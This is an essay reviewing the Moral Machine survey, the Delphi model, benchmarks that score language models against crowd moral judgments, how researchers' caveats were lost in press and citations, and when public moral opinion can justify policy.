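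Most dilemmas have several features, and the two groups may agree about some of them. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what averaging does then. They treat each group's weights as an arrow, so that a wider angle between the two arrows means more frequent disagreement. The averaged weights form a third arrow between them. If everyone answers honestly, the minority's share of the disputed cases is the angle between the average and the majority, divided by the angle between the minority and the majority. For a 60–40 split, the formula gives these results:

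| Share of cases in which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes that the 40 win |
|---|---|
| 33% | 39% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 83% | 26% |
| 94% | 11% |
| 100% | 0% |

Averaging usually gives the 40 percent minority some share, whereas a majority vote in each case would give them none. But their share is always below 40 percent, and it shrinks as the disagreement grows.

Feffer and colleagues also considered groups that misreport their views to get their way. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that pull the average back to exactly what it wants. In some cases the two sides would keep changing their answers and never settle, but whenever there is a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

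This analysis assumes that there are only two groups and that everyone within a group holds the same views, though Feffer and colleagues argue that the problems would remain if views within each group varied. The part about misreporting hardly applies to the existing Moral Machine data, because visitors had no reason to think that their answers would be used to program a car. It would matter if a carmaker announced that it would use the next round of answers to program its cars.

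Choosing one voter at random for each decision would give the 40 their way 40 percent of the time over the long run, and nobody would gain by lying. Feffer and colleagues note the objection that this leaves too much to chance in momentous decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) explores another remedy: keeping the voters' models separate and applying voting rules that divide a long series of decisions among them. The paper tests this approach on Moral Machine data, with one model for each country.

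Giving each group of voters a proportional share of the decisions may be the wrong goal. Colleagues who disagree about where to have lunch can take turns, but if 40 of 100 voters want cars to hit the old rather than the young, letting them decide 40 percent of crashes gives pensioners no justification for the resulting deaths. Feffer and colleagues themselves think that better voting methods will not reconcile conflicting values, and that people may also need ways to debate those values.

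### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a program that gave short moral verdicts on almost any everyday situation a user typed in. The team's first paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), describes the training data as 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations, taken from existing datasets that crowdworkers had labelled. Delphi could handle some subtle changes of context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

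Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and that users easily drew racist and pro-genocidal answers from it. Within days the team added a disclaimer that the model's outputs "should not be used for advice for humans", and soon afterwards users had to accept a set of conditions before they could ask anything.

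The Delphi team called their program a model of descriptive ethics. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues replied that a program that produces moral judgments cannot avoid being normative. They considered this a more fundamental problem than the program's bad answers.

This goes slightly too far, because a program could output "most of our American crowdworkers would call this wrong", which is only a prediction. But Delphi's output didn't mention the crowdworkers, which made it a moral verdict.

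Talat and colleagues have a stronger objection to averaging. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, since anyone can check what an ox weighs. Even someone who believes in moral truth has to admit that no scale can test the crowd's moral answer. They point out that in parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn those prejudices. Societies have abandoned such views through debate and dissent, but when a verdict is an average, no one is accountable for it and the user has nobody to debate with.

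The team's later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), addresses some of these objections. It describes Delphi as a system that predicts the judgments of US participants, most of them educated and white. The team releases the data "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness" of the judgments. This narrower description fits an earlier finding by other researchers, in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), that Delphi tends to mirror the moral principles of the groups who labelled its data.

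Jiang and colleagues defend their method by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that patterns in people's judgments about many cases could reveal their underlying values. Rawls later added that ethical theory must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can correct popular beliefs. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdworkers share prejudices and that a system like Delphi needs principles imposed from above. This is a large concession, because it means treating the crowd's judgments as moral evidence rather than as a mandate.

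The scoring is less careful. On new examples, Delphi's output matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. Counting every mismatch as an error is fine if the task is to predict what these people would say. But Jiang and colleagues also take the other models' lower scores as a sign of their "limited inherent moral sense". A model could also score lower because its verdicts were better than the crowdworkers'.

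Delphi has been shown to work as a component in a group of AI systems. A disclaimer protects only people who read it, and nobody reads it when Delphi's output goes straight into another program.

### Scoring language models against the crowd

Researchers now give language models Moral Machine dilemmas and measure how far the models' choices differ from the visitors'. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations this way, using a method from a 2024 paper. Each model answered 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto calculated each model's preference on each of the nine factors, as Awad and colleagues had done for people, and combined the nine gaps between the model and the human average into one distance.

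Takemoto found that larger models were closer to the human average. The distance was proportional to size to the power of −0.10, where size is the number of adjustable values in the model, so a tenfold increase in size would reduce the distance by about 21 percent. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer.

Takemoto treats a model's distance from the average as error. The paper describes closeness to the average as a moral judgment capability, and states that for such judgments "correctness is defined by alignment with human preferences rather than factual accuracy". It recommends larger models, or models with extended reasoning, as more reliable where ethical failures would have serious consequences. Takemoto adds that the measure refers to this particular set of preferences, mostly from Western countries, not to a universal moral standard. But without such a standard,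 a smaller distance gives no reason to trust a model with ethical decisions.

A model might match the visitors on eight factors but ignore age, as German law requires of driverless vehicles. The visitors' preference for the young was 0.49, so the model's distance from them is 0.49. A model that also matches their preference for the young has a distance of zero, and ranks as the better moral judge. A model that ignores social status would likewise rank below one that matches the visitors' preference on it.

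Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, are more cautious about what the averages mean but score models in a similar way. They tested 19 models in 107 languages on six factors. They call the human answers the "ground truth" and a model's distance from them "misalignment", although they also write that the data do not prescribe how systems should act. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama family, had misalignment scores below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to about 2.45.

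GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model, had the worst score, partly because it always chose to save people over pets. Moral Machine visitors did so in only about 79 percent of choices, so Jin and colleagues count the model's consistency as a failure to capture the nuances of human judgment. Germany's ethics commission made saving people over pets a rule. A researcher simulating the website's visitors should prefer a model that sometimes saves a pet over a person, but hardly anyone would want such a model in a car.

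The score can also pick up something worrying. The models furthest from the human average tended to have extreme preferences for saving women, the young and people of high status. Such strong discrimination is a good reason to be wary of those models, but it is evident without comparing them to the human average.

Jin and colleagues found that many models gave definite answers about species and the number of lives but avoided choosing on sensitive subjects such as gender. To reduce refusals, the researchers wrote the start of the answer, so that the model only had to complete a sentence about whom the car should save. The refusals resemble the equal-treatment answer that nearly everyone chose on gender in Bigman and Gray's study, so forcing a choice may remove the response closest to what people want.

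### A difference or an error?

Researchers can use the human average as a reference point for comparing models without treating it as the right answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), for example, reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on different normative preferences, then compared their choices in self-driving car dilemmas with the human results to see whether different training produces different patterns of judgment.

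*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) also reports gaps between models and people mainly as differences. It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into broad types such as care, fairness and loyalty, to compare many models with a nationally representative sample of people. The gaps grew as the models became more capable, whereas in Takemoto's test larger models were closer to people. The two studies used different questions and human samples, so both results may be correct. But a developer who wants a model to match "human values" would have to choose which people to match and which questions to use, and that choice could reverse the ranking of the models.

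Researchers often treat the reference answer as correct. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models in *Beyond Verdicts*. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or expert opinion, and only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it did not match. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single answer to match. They would judge models on the quality of their reasoning and on whether their verdicts are reasonable and consistent.

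Testers would still have to decide what counts as reasonable, and people will disagree about that too. But they would have to defend their decision, whereas adopting the Moral Machine averages would let them leave the moral choice unstated.

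## How do authors' caveats get lost?

Takemoto's test uses the Moral Machine averages as the correct answers, yet the researchers who collected them had warned in *Nature* that policymakers need not follow public opinion and that visitors to the website may not represent the public. Tracing the researchers' main finding from one text to the next shows where these warnings disappeared, and whether a claim about what people prefer ever became a claim about what cars should do.

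### From the manuscript to the benchmark

Some cautions disappeared before the study reached the press. In the abstract of their accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues separated strong preferences, such as sparing more lives, from weak ones, such as sparing women. The abstract printed in *Nature* lacks that distinction, and neither abstract contains either warning. In both, the researchers promise to discuss how the preferences can contribute to "socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". Someone who read only the abstract would learn that millions of people had answered and that their answers might help shape ethical principles, but not that the researchers thought officials could reject those answers.

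MIT announced the results in an MIT News article titled *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* The title is a question about what should be done, but most of the text is about what people prefer. Awad distinguishes the two when he says of the cars' moral decisions, "We don't know yet how they should do that." The announcement omits both warnings, though a careful reader might guess from the phrase "online game" that the participants were volunteers. Awad also says that people "seem to approve of" sparing humans, larger groups and the young. This goes further than the data support, because visitors had to pick which group would die and may not have approved of either outcome.

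The World Economic Forum then republished the MIT News article on its website, credited to Dizikes, as *A self-driving car can choose who dies in a fatal crash*. The new headline replaced a question about what cars should do with a statement about what they can do, which the study had not tested. The rest of the article was almost unchanged. It still gave the number of visitors who completed the demographic survey as 491,921, while the number in the *Nature* paper is 492,921, so apparently nobody at the Forum had checked the text against the paper. Republishing an article without such a check is unlikely to restore a caveat that the article left out.

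Planetizen (2018), a news site for urban planners, quoted the announcement's sentence on the three strongest preferences. It also said the question of how to program the cars had "almost no resolution", so its readers had no reason to think the survey had settled it.

MIT News also lists 13 press stories about the project, with a sentence or two from each. Most of the extracts describe the survey or the researchers' hope for a public conversation, but two go further than the paper did. In *Nature*, Awad and colleagues had written that manufacturers and policymakers should be, "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of local preferences, meaning that they should at least know about them. Fast Company reported the researchers as believing that carmakers and politicians "will need to take all of these variations into account" when they design systems and regulations. Fortune wrote that global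 carmakers "will need to use the findings" to change at least how they sell their cars, and perhaps how the cars operate. Both outlets turned the minimum of knowing about the preferences into a need to act on them, although neither told carmakers to spare the young.

These extracts are too short to show which warnings appeared elsewhere in the stories. Some journalists did pass on a caution. VentureBeat, for example, quoted Bonnefon on the site's limits. By contrast, Sophos headlined its 2018 article *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash*, although no car had learned anything from the survey.

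Later academic and policy writers treated the warnings very differently. Awad and colleagues put a caution in the summary box at the start of their 2020 article, where hurried readers would see it. They wrote that surveys can help to identify what citizens expect, but that "they raise numerous concerns". The European Commission's expert group cited the *Nature* paper only when defining a dilemma, so it had little need of either warning. Takemoto kept a version of the warning about the sample, noting that the preferences came mostly from Western countries, but contradicted the warning about following the public.

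| Version | Warnings that survive | What happens to "people prefer" |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, abstract, 2018 | Neither | Unchanged |
| Awad and colleagues, main text, 2018 | Both | Mostly unchanged, apart from the hope that machines will follow a community's preferences |
| MIT News | Neither | Unchanged, and Awad leaves open what cars should do |
| Dizikes, on the Forum's website | Neither | Unchanged |
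| Fast Company and Fortune, extracts | Neither | Companies must act on the preferences |
| European expert group, 2020 | Neither, and a context citation hardly needs them | Unchanged |
| Awad and colleagues, 2020 | The warning about following the public | Mostly unchanged |
| Takemoto, 2026 | A version of the warning about the sample | A correct judgment is one that matches the preferences |

The caveats disappeared early, but the finding changed less than one might expect. The clearest move from "is" to "ought" came in a research paper that used the study's results directly, so careless journalism does not explain it.

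### What happens to other research

Larger studies of how research claims change cover medicine, irrigation and science in general. They apply to moral surveys only by analogy, some more closely than others.

The closest evidence comes from health news, where writers who turn findings into advice also move from what is to what people should do. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. Where they could compare advice, 40 percent of the releases gave more direct or explicit advice than the paper did. When a release exaggerated the advice, 58 percent of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 17 percent when it did not. Much of the exaggeration in the news was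 therefore already in the universities' press releases.

In a second study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) examined 534 more press releases, from journals including *Nature*. Only 15 percent of the releases that gave explicit advice attached a caveat to it. The odds that a news story included a caveat were nearly ten times as high when the release had one. Caveats did not seem to put journalists off. Of the releases with caveated advice, 48 percent led to news coverage, against 56 percent of those with uncaveated advice. Only 29 releases had caveated advice, though, so a modest loss of coverage remains possible. The study was also observational, and some research may attract more caveats from everyone who writes about it. Still, if MIT had included the two warnings, more journalists would probably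 have repeated them.

Academic citation can distort a claim even without press coverage. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced through 242 papers and 675 citations the belief that muscles affected by the disease inclusion body myositis produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. Of the ten papers that reported relevant data, four supported the belief and six weakened or refuted it, but the four received 94 percent of the citations.

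Greenberg also found citations that changed what a source had reported. One research team had found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and the protein in only a few muscle fibres of the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation, and over the next ten years those citations became part of 7,848 chains of citation supporting the belief. In another case, researchers had suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited them and said without qualification that the deposits come first, although nobody had produced new data in between.

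Bigman and Gray found that most people choose equal treatment when given the option, and this finding is the Moral Machine's equivalent of the six neglected papers. A policy document that cites the Moral Machine as proof that the public wants cars to favour women, and ignores Bigman and Gray, would repeat the bias that Greenberg described. But Greenberg's example covers only one medical belief, so it cannot show how often this happens. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in the literature on a type of lung surgery, where 51 follow-up studies and the papers they cited included only two citations of an article questioning whether the surgery works.

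Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) offer the more useful comparison for policy in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*. They traced two figures through 3,693 documents, including reports from the World Bank and the United Nations. The figures were that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and takes 70 percent of the freshwater people withdraw. Between 60 and 80 percent of the citation chains ended in a document that had no supporting data or did not contain the figure.

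Puy and colleagues also counted how often hedges disappeared. In 9 percent of citation chains, somebody had turned a qualified statement, such as "40–45 percent", into a plain fact. But in about 8 percent, somebody had added a qualification that the source lacked. This looks more like carelessness than a steady drift towards certainty. If moral surveys were cited the same way, many of the citations would be inaccurate, but they would not necessarily push policy towards following the majority.

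### When a language model writes the summary

Many people now learn about research from a chatbot. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. For 100 medical articles that also had summaries by human experts, the odds of finding a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception, as their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

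Peters and Chin-Yee counted three kinds of broadening, in which a model dropped the limits on who a result applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. The third kind would turn "people prefer" into "cars should". In one example, a model changed a statement that results supported using the Mediterranean diet to say that the diet "should be considered".

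Language models rarely turned a description into a recommendation, however. Peters and Chin-Yee reported each kind of change separately for the four older models. Added together, their counts show that 40 of 1,600 summaries made this change and 58 did the opposite. The models far more often made a result sound as though it applied to everyone. A typical mistake with the Moral Machine would therefore be "People prefer to spare the young", which leaves out that the people were visitors to a website and had to choose, but is not a recommendation about how to program cars.

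Linguists call such unquantified statements generics. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 preferred them for describing research, while the people surveyed clearly disliked them. Developers have since released newer models, so neither study shows how often today's chatbots make these mistakes.

A model can also miss a warning because it has only the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of each article's main claim in different sections. In six of eight journals, mostly scientific and technical, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the social science and humanities journals it was about equally strong throughout. This does little to explain the Moral Machine case, where the abstract leaves out the warning rather than overstating the claim.

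### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

The simplest explanation is that the *Nature* paper contains both an invitation and warnings, but its abstract includes only the invitation. Later writers may have read no further, or they may have read everything and quoted what suited them, though both possibilities are conjecture. Takemoto uses only some of the warnings, which suggests that caveats can get lost even when a writer has read the paper.

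The phrase "socially acceptable" may also have misled people, because it can mean either that the public will put up with a rule, which is a forecast, or that the public ought to accept it, which is a moral judgment. Awad and colleagues mostly mean the first, since they worry that people will refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads. But the abstract places the phrase beside "principles for machine ethics", where it is natural to read it in the second sense. However, none of the later texts traced here shows that this ambiguity caused a mistake.

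Officials may want a number they can cite. Puy and colleagues argue that statistics spread because they stir emotion, help authors join a field and make hard problems look simple. They measured how the irrigation figures spread but did not test these explanations. British officials quoted a figure when they recommended labels for self-driving vehicles. NICE's chairman, however, appealed to public preferences that hardly anyone had measured, so officials don't always need a number.

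The need for a number is more obvious in machine ethics, where researchers need reference answers to score a language model, and the Moral Machine provides nine. A warning that the public may be wrong is awkward for such a test, because it implies that a model could disagree with the public and be right. This may encourage researchers to drop the warning, though that is only a reasonable guess.

*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* attributes most exaggeration by press officers to a wish to be clear, accessible and striking, rather than an intention to mislead. This is also an opinion rather than a measurement. The reduction reported in the title at least suggests that press officers can change their habits.

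Researchers who become advisers could also promote their own surveys. Bonnefon held both roles, but no harm is documented in his case, because the European expert group he chaired gave his survey no role in choosing its principles. An adviser who knows a study's weaknesses may even be less likely to misuse it than an official who has seen only the headline, though one case can't show that.

### Are most of these citations harmless?

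A sceptic could accept all this but argue that the missing warnings rarely matter. Policy writers often cite a survey only as context, and then have no reason to add that the public may be wrong. None of the vehicle documents discussed earlier bases a binding rule on survey preferences about whom to spare. The irrigation figures, too, usually appear in a study's opening lines, to show that the subject is important.

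This is a strong reply, but a background fact can become a premise in someone else's argument. The World Bank used the 70 percent figure to argue that farms will have to give up water to cities and industry. A survey cited only as background can still misinform readers about what the public thinks.

A count of policy citations could settle how common each use is, if it met several conditions:

1. **It would have to find uncited claims.** Puy and colleagues found that policy documents rarely cite a source for the irrigation figures. Researchers would therefore need to search for the survey's findings as well as its title, and in more languages than English.
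2. **It would have to classify passages.** Two people working separately would label each passage as context, forecast, moral evidence or mandate, with a further label for passages too vague to classify.
3. **It would have to record which warnings mattered.** Omitting the warning about following the public is a fault only if the drafters used the survey to support a rule. Omitting the warning about the sample matters whenever they state what the public thinks.
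4. **It would have to test dependence.** For each recommendation, the researchers would ask whether it would still have a justification without the survey.

Software could help with part of this. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* describes a machine-readable format for citations that a program can use to draw a citation network. Someone would still have to read each passage to see how the drafters used the survey.

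The sceptic would be right if nearly all the citations gave accurate context, and if the few drafters who based a rule on a survey explained why public opinion should count. She would be wrong if a substantial share of recommendations depended on a survey without that explanation. Evidence that later documents regularly turned preferences into requirements, and seldom did the reverse, would also weaken her case.

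The sample would have to be large, because misuse may be rare. If researchers examined 30 randomly chosen documents and found none that used a survey as a mandate, the true share of such documents could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 300 documents, the limit would fall to about 1 percent. Researchers should also report binding rules separately from advice, since one regulation on whom cars should hit would matter more than many introductions that cite a survey carelessly.

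## When can public moral opinion justify a policy?

A drafter who quotes a survey accurately, with all its caveats, still has to explain why public opinion should affect the rule. Some critics of the Moral Machine deny that public opinion should have this role. The Moral Machine researchers reply that a technology is no use if people refuse it. Others appeal to citizens' right to shape their laws, or treat widely shared judgments as fallible evidence of what is right. These three justifications rely on different premises and don't all support the same policies.

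### Opinion has no authority

The British philosopher John Harris was the study's harshest critic. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he reduces the researchers' case to four steps:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen in a crash.
2. Use the answer to claim popular acceptance, and to persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars contain the best solutions.
3. Treat the public's agreement as a moral licence for its preferences.
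4. Conclude that manufacturers may program cars to sacrifice people outside the vehicle in order to save those inside.

Harris thinks the argument fails at every step. The worst failure is at step 3, which treats what is popular as permissible. He compares this to settling the shape of the earth by asking people which answer they would like, in a remark that Paulo and colleagues quote.

This is unfair to the researchers, who had written that policymakers need not follow public opinion. It also fits their results badly, since visitors slightly preferred sparing pedestrians to sparing passengers. But it describes well what goes wrong when someone uses a survey as a mandate without defending the premise.

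Harris also argues from English law that an online game can hardly settle many deaths in advance, given how carefully courts treat a single one. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate their cabin boy to stay alive. In 2000 the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die. It did so only after a long legal process, and a note in *The Immoral Machine* points out that the judgment applied to that case alone.

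Paulo and colleagues answer that a preference isn't immoral just because it conflicts with current law. If it were, nobody could criticise a law on moral grounds. They add that these cases arose from emergencies, whereas regulators write general rules beforehand and parliaments can change the law. These replies are sound, but they show only that the law could follow public opinion and don't answer Harris's question of why it should.

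Harris's alternative to relying on public opinion is moral argument. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, approvingly quotes Harris's statement that anyone who resolves a dilemma must show how its competing considerations "have been weighed carefully one against another". But careful people weigh them differently. Harris holds that people who want to live have equal claims to life-saving treatment, at least until they have had a "fair innings" of about 70 years. Savulescu thinks this commits Harris to tossing a coin between rescuing one sailor and rescuing five, so that all six have the same chance. A utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, would rescue the five. An official who ignores public opinion therefore still has to choose between philosophers' conflicting views.

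Similar objections apply to theories that define right action by what people want. *To the shoemakers and the ship builders* (Tasioulas, 2025) criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that the right act is the one that best fulfils human preferences, arguing that this view turns ethics into a technical exercise in prediction and optimisation.

Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler make a narrower case in *Programming Away Human Rights and Responsibilities?* (2020). Lütge had served on Germany's ethics commission. They accept that the Moral Machine data are philosophically useful, but argue that using the data as the basis for worldwide principles for machines would violate human dignity and basic human rights law. They reason that individual rights limit what a majority may impose.

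Officials can apply this argument more easily than Harris's, because constitutions and treaties already bind them. But it leaves many questions unanswered. For example, rights may forbid programming a self-driving car to rank people by age without determining how much room the car should leave a cyclist.

Even on age, medical practice doesn't always follow the principle neatly. According to Savulescu, many people in Britain believed during the COVID-19 pandemic that age limits for ventilators would be unlawful discrimination, so doctors instead assessed "frailty", a proxy for a patient's chance of survival, length of survival and quality of life. Defenders of the rights argument need to explain why doctors may consider how long a patient is likely to live if a car's programmers may not consider this about the people it could hit. One possible answer is that choosing whom to help is different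 from choosing whom a car will hit.

### People have to accept the cars

"The Moral Machine Experiment" argues mainly from consequences. Self-driving cars can prevent deaths only if people buy them and tolerate them on the roads, so a rule that the public hates could lead to more deaths.

Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in some country, and that whether the cars consider age would affect who dies in only five crashes a year. If a rule against considering age delayed the cars by a month, about 83 people would die because of the delay. The rule would take more than 16 years to affect 83 crashes, and it would not change the number of deaths in them. On these invented figures, it seems officials should adopt whatever rule gets the cars onto the road soonest.

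But the same arithmetic would support a rule that spared members of the buyers' own ethnic group, if enough buyers insisted on it. Savulescu and colleagues say that officials should ignore such a preference however strong it is, and hardly anyone would disagree. The need for acceptance can therefore help officials choose among permissible rules, but it can't show which rules are permissible.

An expected backlash justifies choosing the public's preferred rule from among the permissible ones only if that is the best way to gain acceptance. An official who expects a backlash could change the rule, but she could also explain it better or offer buyers an incentive. The Moral Machine researchers write in Behavioral Scientist that experts who dismiss the public's preferences must "think carefully about how they will explain their choices". Explanation sometimes works, as it did in the British workshops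 on the "careful and competent" standard.

Using public acceptance to justify a policy also gives the most influence to people who can refuse the product. A buyer can decide not to buy the car, but an 80-year-old pedestrian can't choose whether to encounter it. If manufacturers program cars according to what sells, her interests will count only if buyers or regulators happen to care about them.

Savulescu and colleagues also reject letting each owner program her own car, even though this would satisfy buyers. They expect that owners would set their cars to save their own families or people like themselves, which would leave everyone worse off.

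The acceptance argument supports finding out what people think and preparing for their reaction. It supports changing a rule only when the new rule is also permissible and when explanation and incentives would work less well.

### Citizens are entitled to shape the law

In *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, Lazar and Klein (2018) argue that the Moral Machine team was right to worry about moral disagreement but chose the wrong tool. They argue that how a society handles disagreement is itself a moral question, and that the answer since the ancient Greeks has been democratic participation rather than adding up preferences. Citizens owe each other reasons, which a survey doesn't record. For example, a human driver who had killed someone could hardly justify it by pointing out that most people would have done the same.

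The premise here is that people who must live under a law are entitled to a say in it, whether or not they are wise. That requires a process that gives them one, and the usual ways of consulting the public differ greatly in how much say they give.

Only a vote can bind people, even if a poll of the same population on the same question gets the same result. Exit polls, for example, do not decide who takes office. In a vote, every eligible citizen can take part on equal terms, people know that the result will take effect, and the losing side can campaign to reverse it. Poll respondents know that their answers have no direct effect, and everyone outside the sample has no say.

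Anyone can take part in a public consultation, but few people do. The Moral Machine researchers describe the American process in Behavioral Scientist. A federal agency that proposes a regulation may receive hundreds of pages of legal analysis from an industry and a few sentences from a private citizen. Often only highly engaged groups know that they can comment, and the technical language puts others off. An agency can learn a lot from the reasons people give, but the number of comments on each side is a poor measure of public opinion.

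A deliberative forum, such as a citizens' assembly, brings a smaller group together to hear evidence and argue. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people would allocate donor kidneys, offers some support for this approach. It reports that discussing cases with participants brought out parts of their reasoning that surveys often miss, and it suggests combining such discussions with citizens' assemblies. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud stress that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, so pollsters seldom capture them objectively. A forum has a setting too, but its members can at least question it and give reasons that others can check.

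Still, nobody elected the members of the forum. Unless a legislature has given them the power to decide, they can only advise.

The democratic argument also needs limits. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70 percent elderly, where a majority votes to have cars spare the elderly. They think majority judgment has an important role in public morality, but not where the majority turns against an identifiable minority. The Moral Machine raises a similar concern, because its visitors were mostly young and preferred to spare the young. However, Savulescu and colleagues note that no demographic factor in the study, including age, reversed any of the nine preferences. Self-interest therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole result.

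Citizens' right to shape the law gives authority to a parliament, or to a referendum held under proper rules. Members of parliament can learn something from a poll about the people they represent, but they still have to decide for themselves how to vote.

### Opinion as fallible evidence

Savulescu and colleagues argue that Harris and an official who simply follows the polls make opposite mistakes. They propose a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and revises either until they fit together. Savulescu and colleagues start from the public's judgments instead of one person's:

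1. Officials collect public attitudes through surveys, citizens' juries and, where possible, evidence of how people behave.
2. They screen the results, removing answers that depend on mood or wording, come from an unrepresentative group, or reflect obvious prejudice.
3. They compare what is left with rival moral theories, principles and professional guidelines.
4. Policymakers deliberate with ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public, and recommend a policy to the democratic process.

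If most reasonable theories support a widespread preference, it has a strong claim to shape policy. If most of them reject it, policymakers should drop it, however popular it is. When the theories divide, Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for deciding, but they think public attitudes should count for much more in these cases than when the theories agree.

Their premise is that a stable, widely shared judgment is a reason for a policy when serious moral theories can explain why it might be right. They give two arguments for this. First, officials can justify such a policy to more people, because supporters of different theories can all endorse it. Second, when nobody knows which theory is correct, a policy that several theories support is a safer choice.

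Screening moral opinions is difficult, partly because what people say can differ from what they do. As an example, Savulescu and colleagues report that fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but that over 90 percent of those who receive the diagnosis do so. They conclude that the surveys offer only a limited basis for policy. But women who choose to be tested may differ from those who don't, so the two figures may partly describe different people. Behaviour under pressure also doesn't always reflect what people think is right.

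### Sparing the young

Savulescu and colleagues apply the method to several Moral Machine preferences, including the preference for sparing the young. They find the data robust enough to use because many thousands of older people, women and others outside the typical group of respondents took part, and because visitors gave similar answers whether they saw pictures or written descriptions.

That verdict looks too generous for the preference about age. The method requires a preference to stay the same when the wording changes in irrelevant ways, and in later surveys this one did not do so reliably. An official who applied the method strictly would ask for more research, but we can still suppose that the preference passes.

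Utilitarians would usually save the younger person, because she has more life ahead of her. Contractualists, in the simplified version that Savulescu and colleagues use, ask what rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Savulescu gives the example of a 20-year-old who would live another 60 years and a 60-year-old who would live another 20. Someone with an equal chance of being either can expect:

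- 30 more years if the rule saves the younger person (half of 60)
- 10 more years if the rule saves the older person (half of 20)
- 20 more years if a coin decides

She should therefore choose the rule that saves the young. Kantians, who hold that everyone has equal dignity, reject any ranking by age, as Germany's commission did.

Two of the three theories thus partly match public opinion. Savulescu and colleagues describe a survey about intensive care in which people favoured the patient who would live much longer, but mostly preferred to toss a coin when the difference was small, such as 40 years against 41. They suggest that a policy might favour saving a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but call for a coin toss between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old, though they leave the question to further deliberation and research.

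Savulescu returned to the question in 2025 but didn't settle it, writing of his own argument, "Where it leads, who knows?" If a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each live another 20 years, utilitarians have no reason to prefer either, but most people in Savulescu's surveys would save the younger one. An argument about what people deserve could explain this, since the younger person has had less life so far. He also says that East Asian societies have no preference for the young, which goes further than the Moral Machine's finding that the preference was weaker in its Eastern cluster.

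Even if people firmly preferred to spare the young, a programmer would still need to know how much more a child's life should count than a pensioner's. Lazar and Klein imagine a car that must choose between a 10 percent risk of killing a child and a 50 percent risk of killing a pensioner. If the child's life counts five times as much, the two options are equally bad, because 0.10 × 5 = 0.50. If it counts for more than that, the car should endanger the pensioner, and if it counts for less, the car should endanger the child. The Moral Machine results don't show whether visitors would count the child's life twice as much as the pensioner's or ten times as much.

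### Sparing people of high status

Savulescu and colleagues list the preference for people of high status but don't analyze it. Their treatment of gender shows how the method would apply to it. They reject the preference for saving women because none of the three theories supports it.

The status preference fails even earlier, at the screening. People may be biased towards executives over homeless people, but most chose to have cars treat both equally when they had that option.

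The theories mostly reject it too. Kantians would say that a homeless man has the same dignity as an executive. Contractualists would say that someone who didn't know which of the two they would be has no reason to give up an equal chance of survival, since each has a life to lose.

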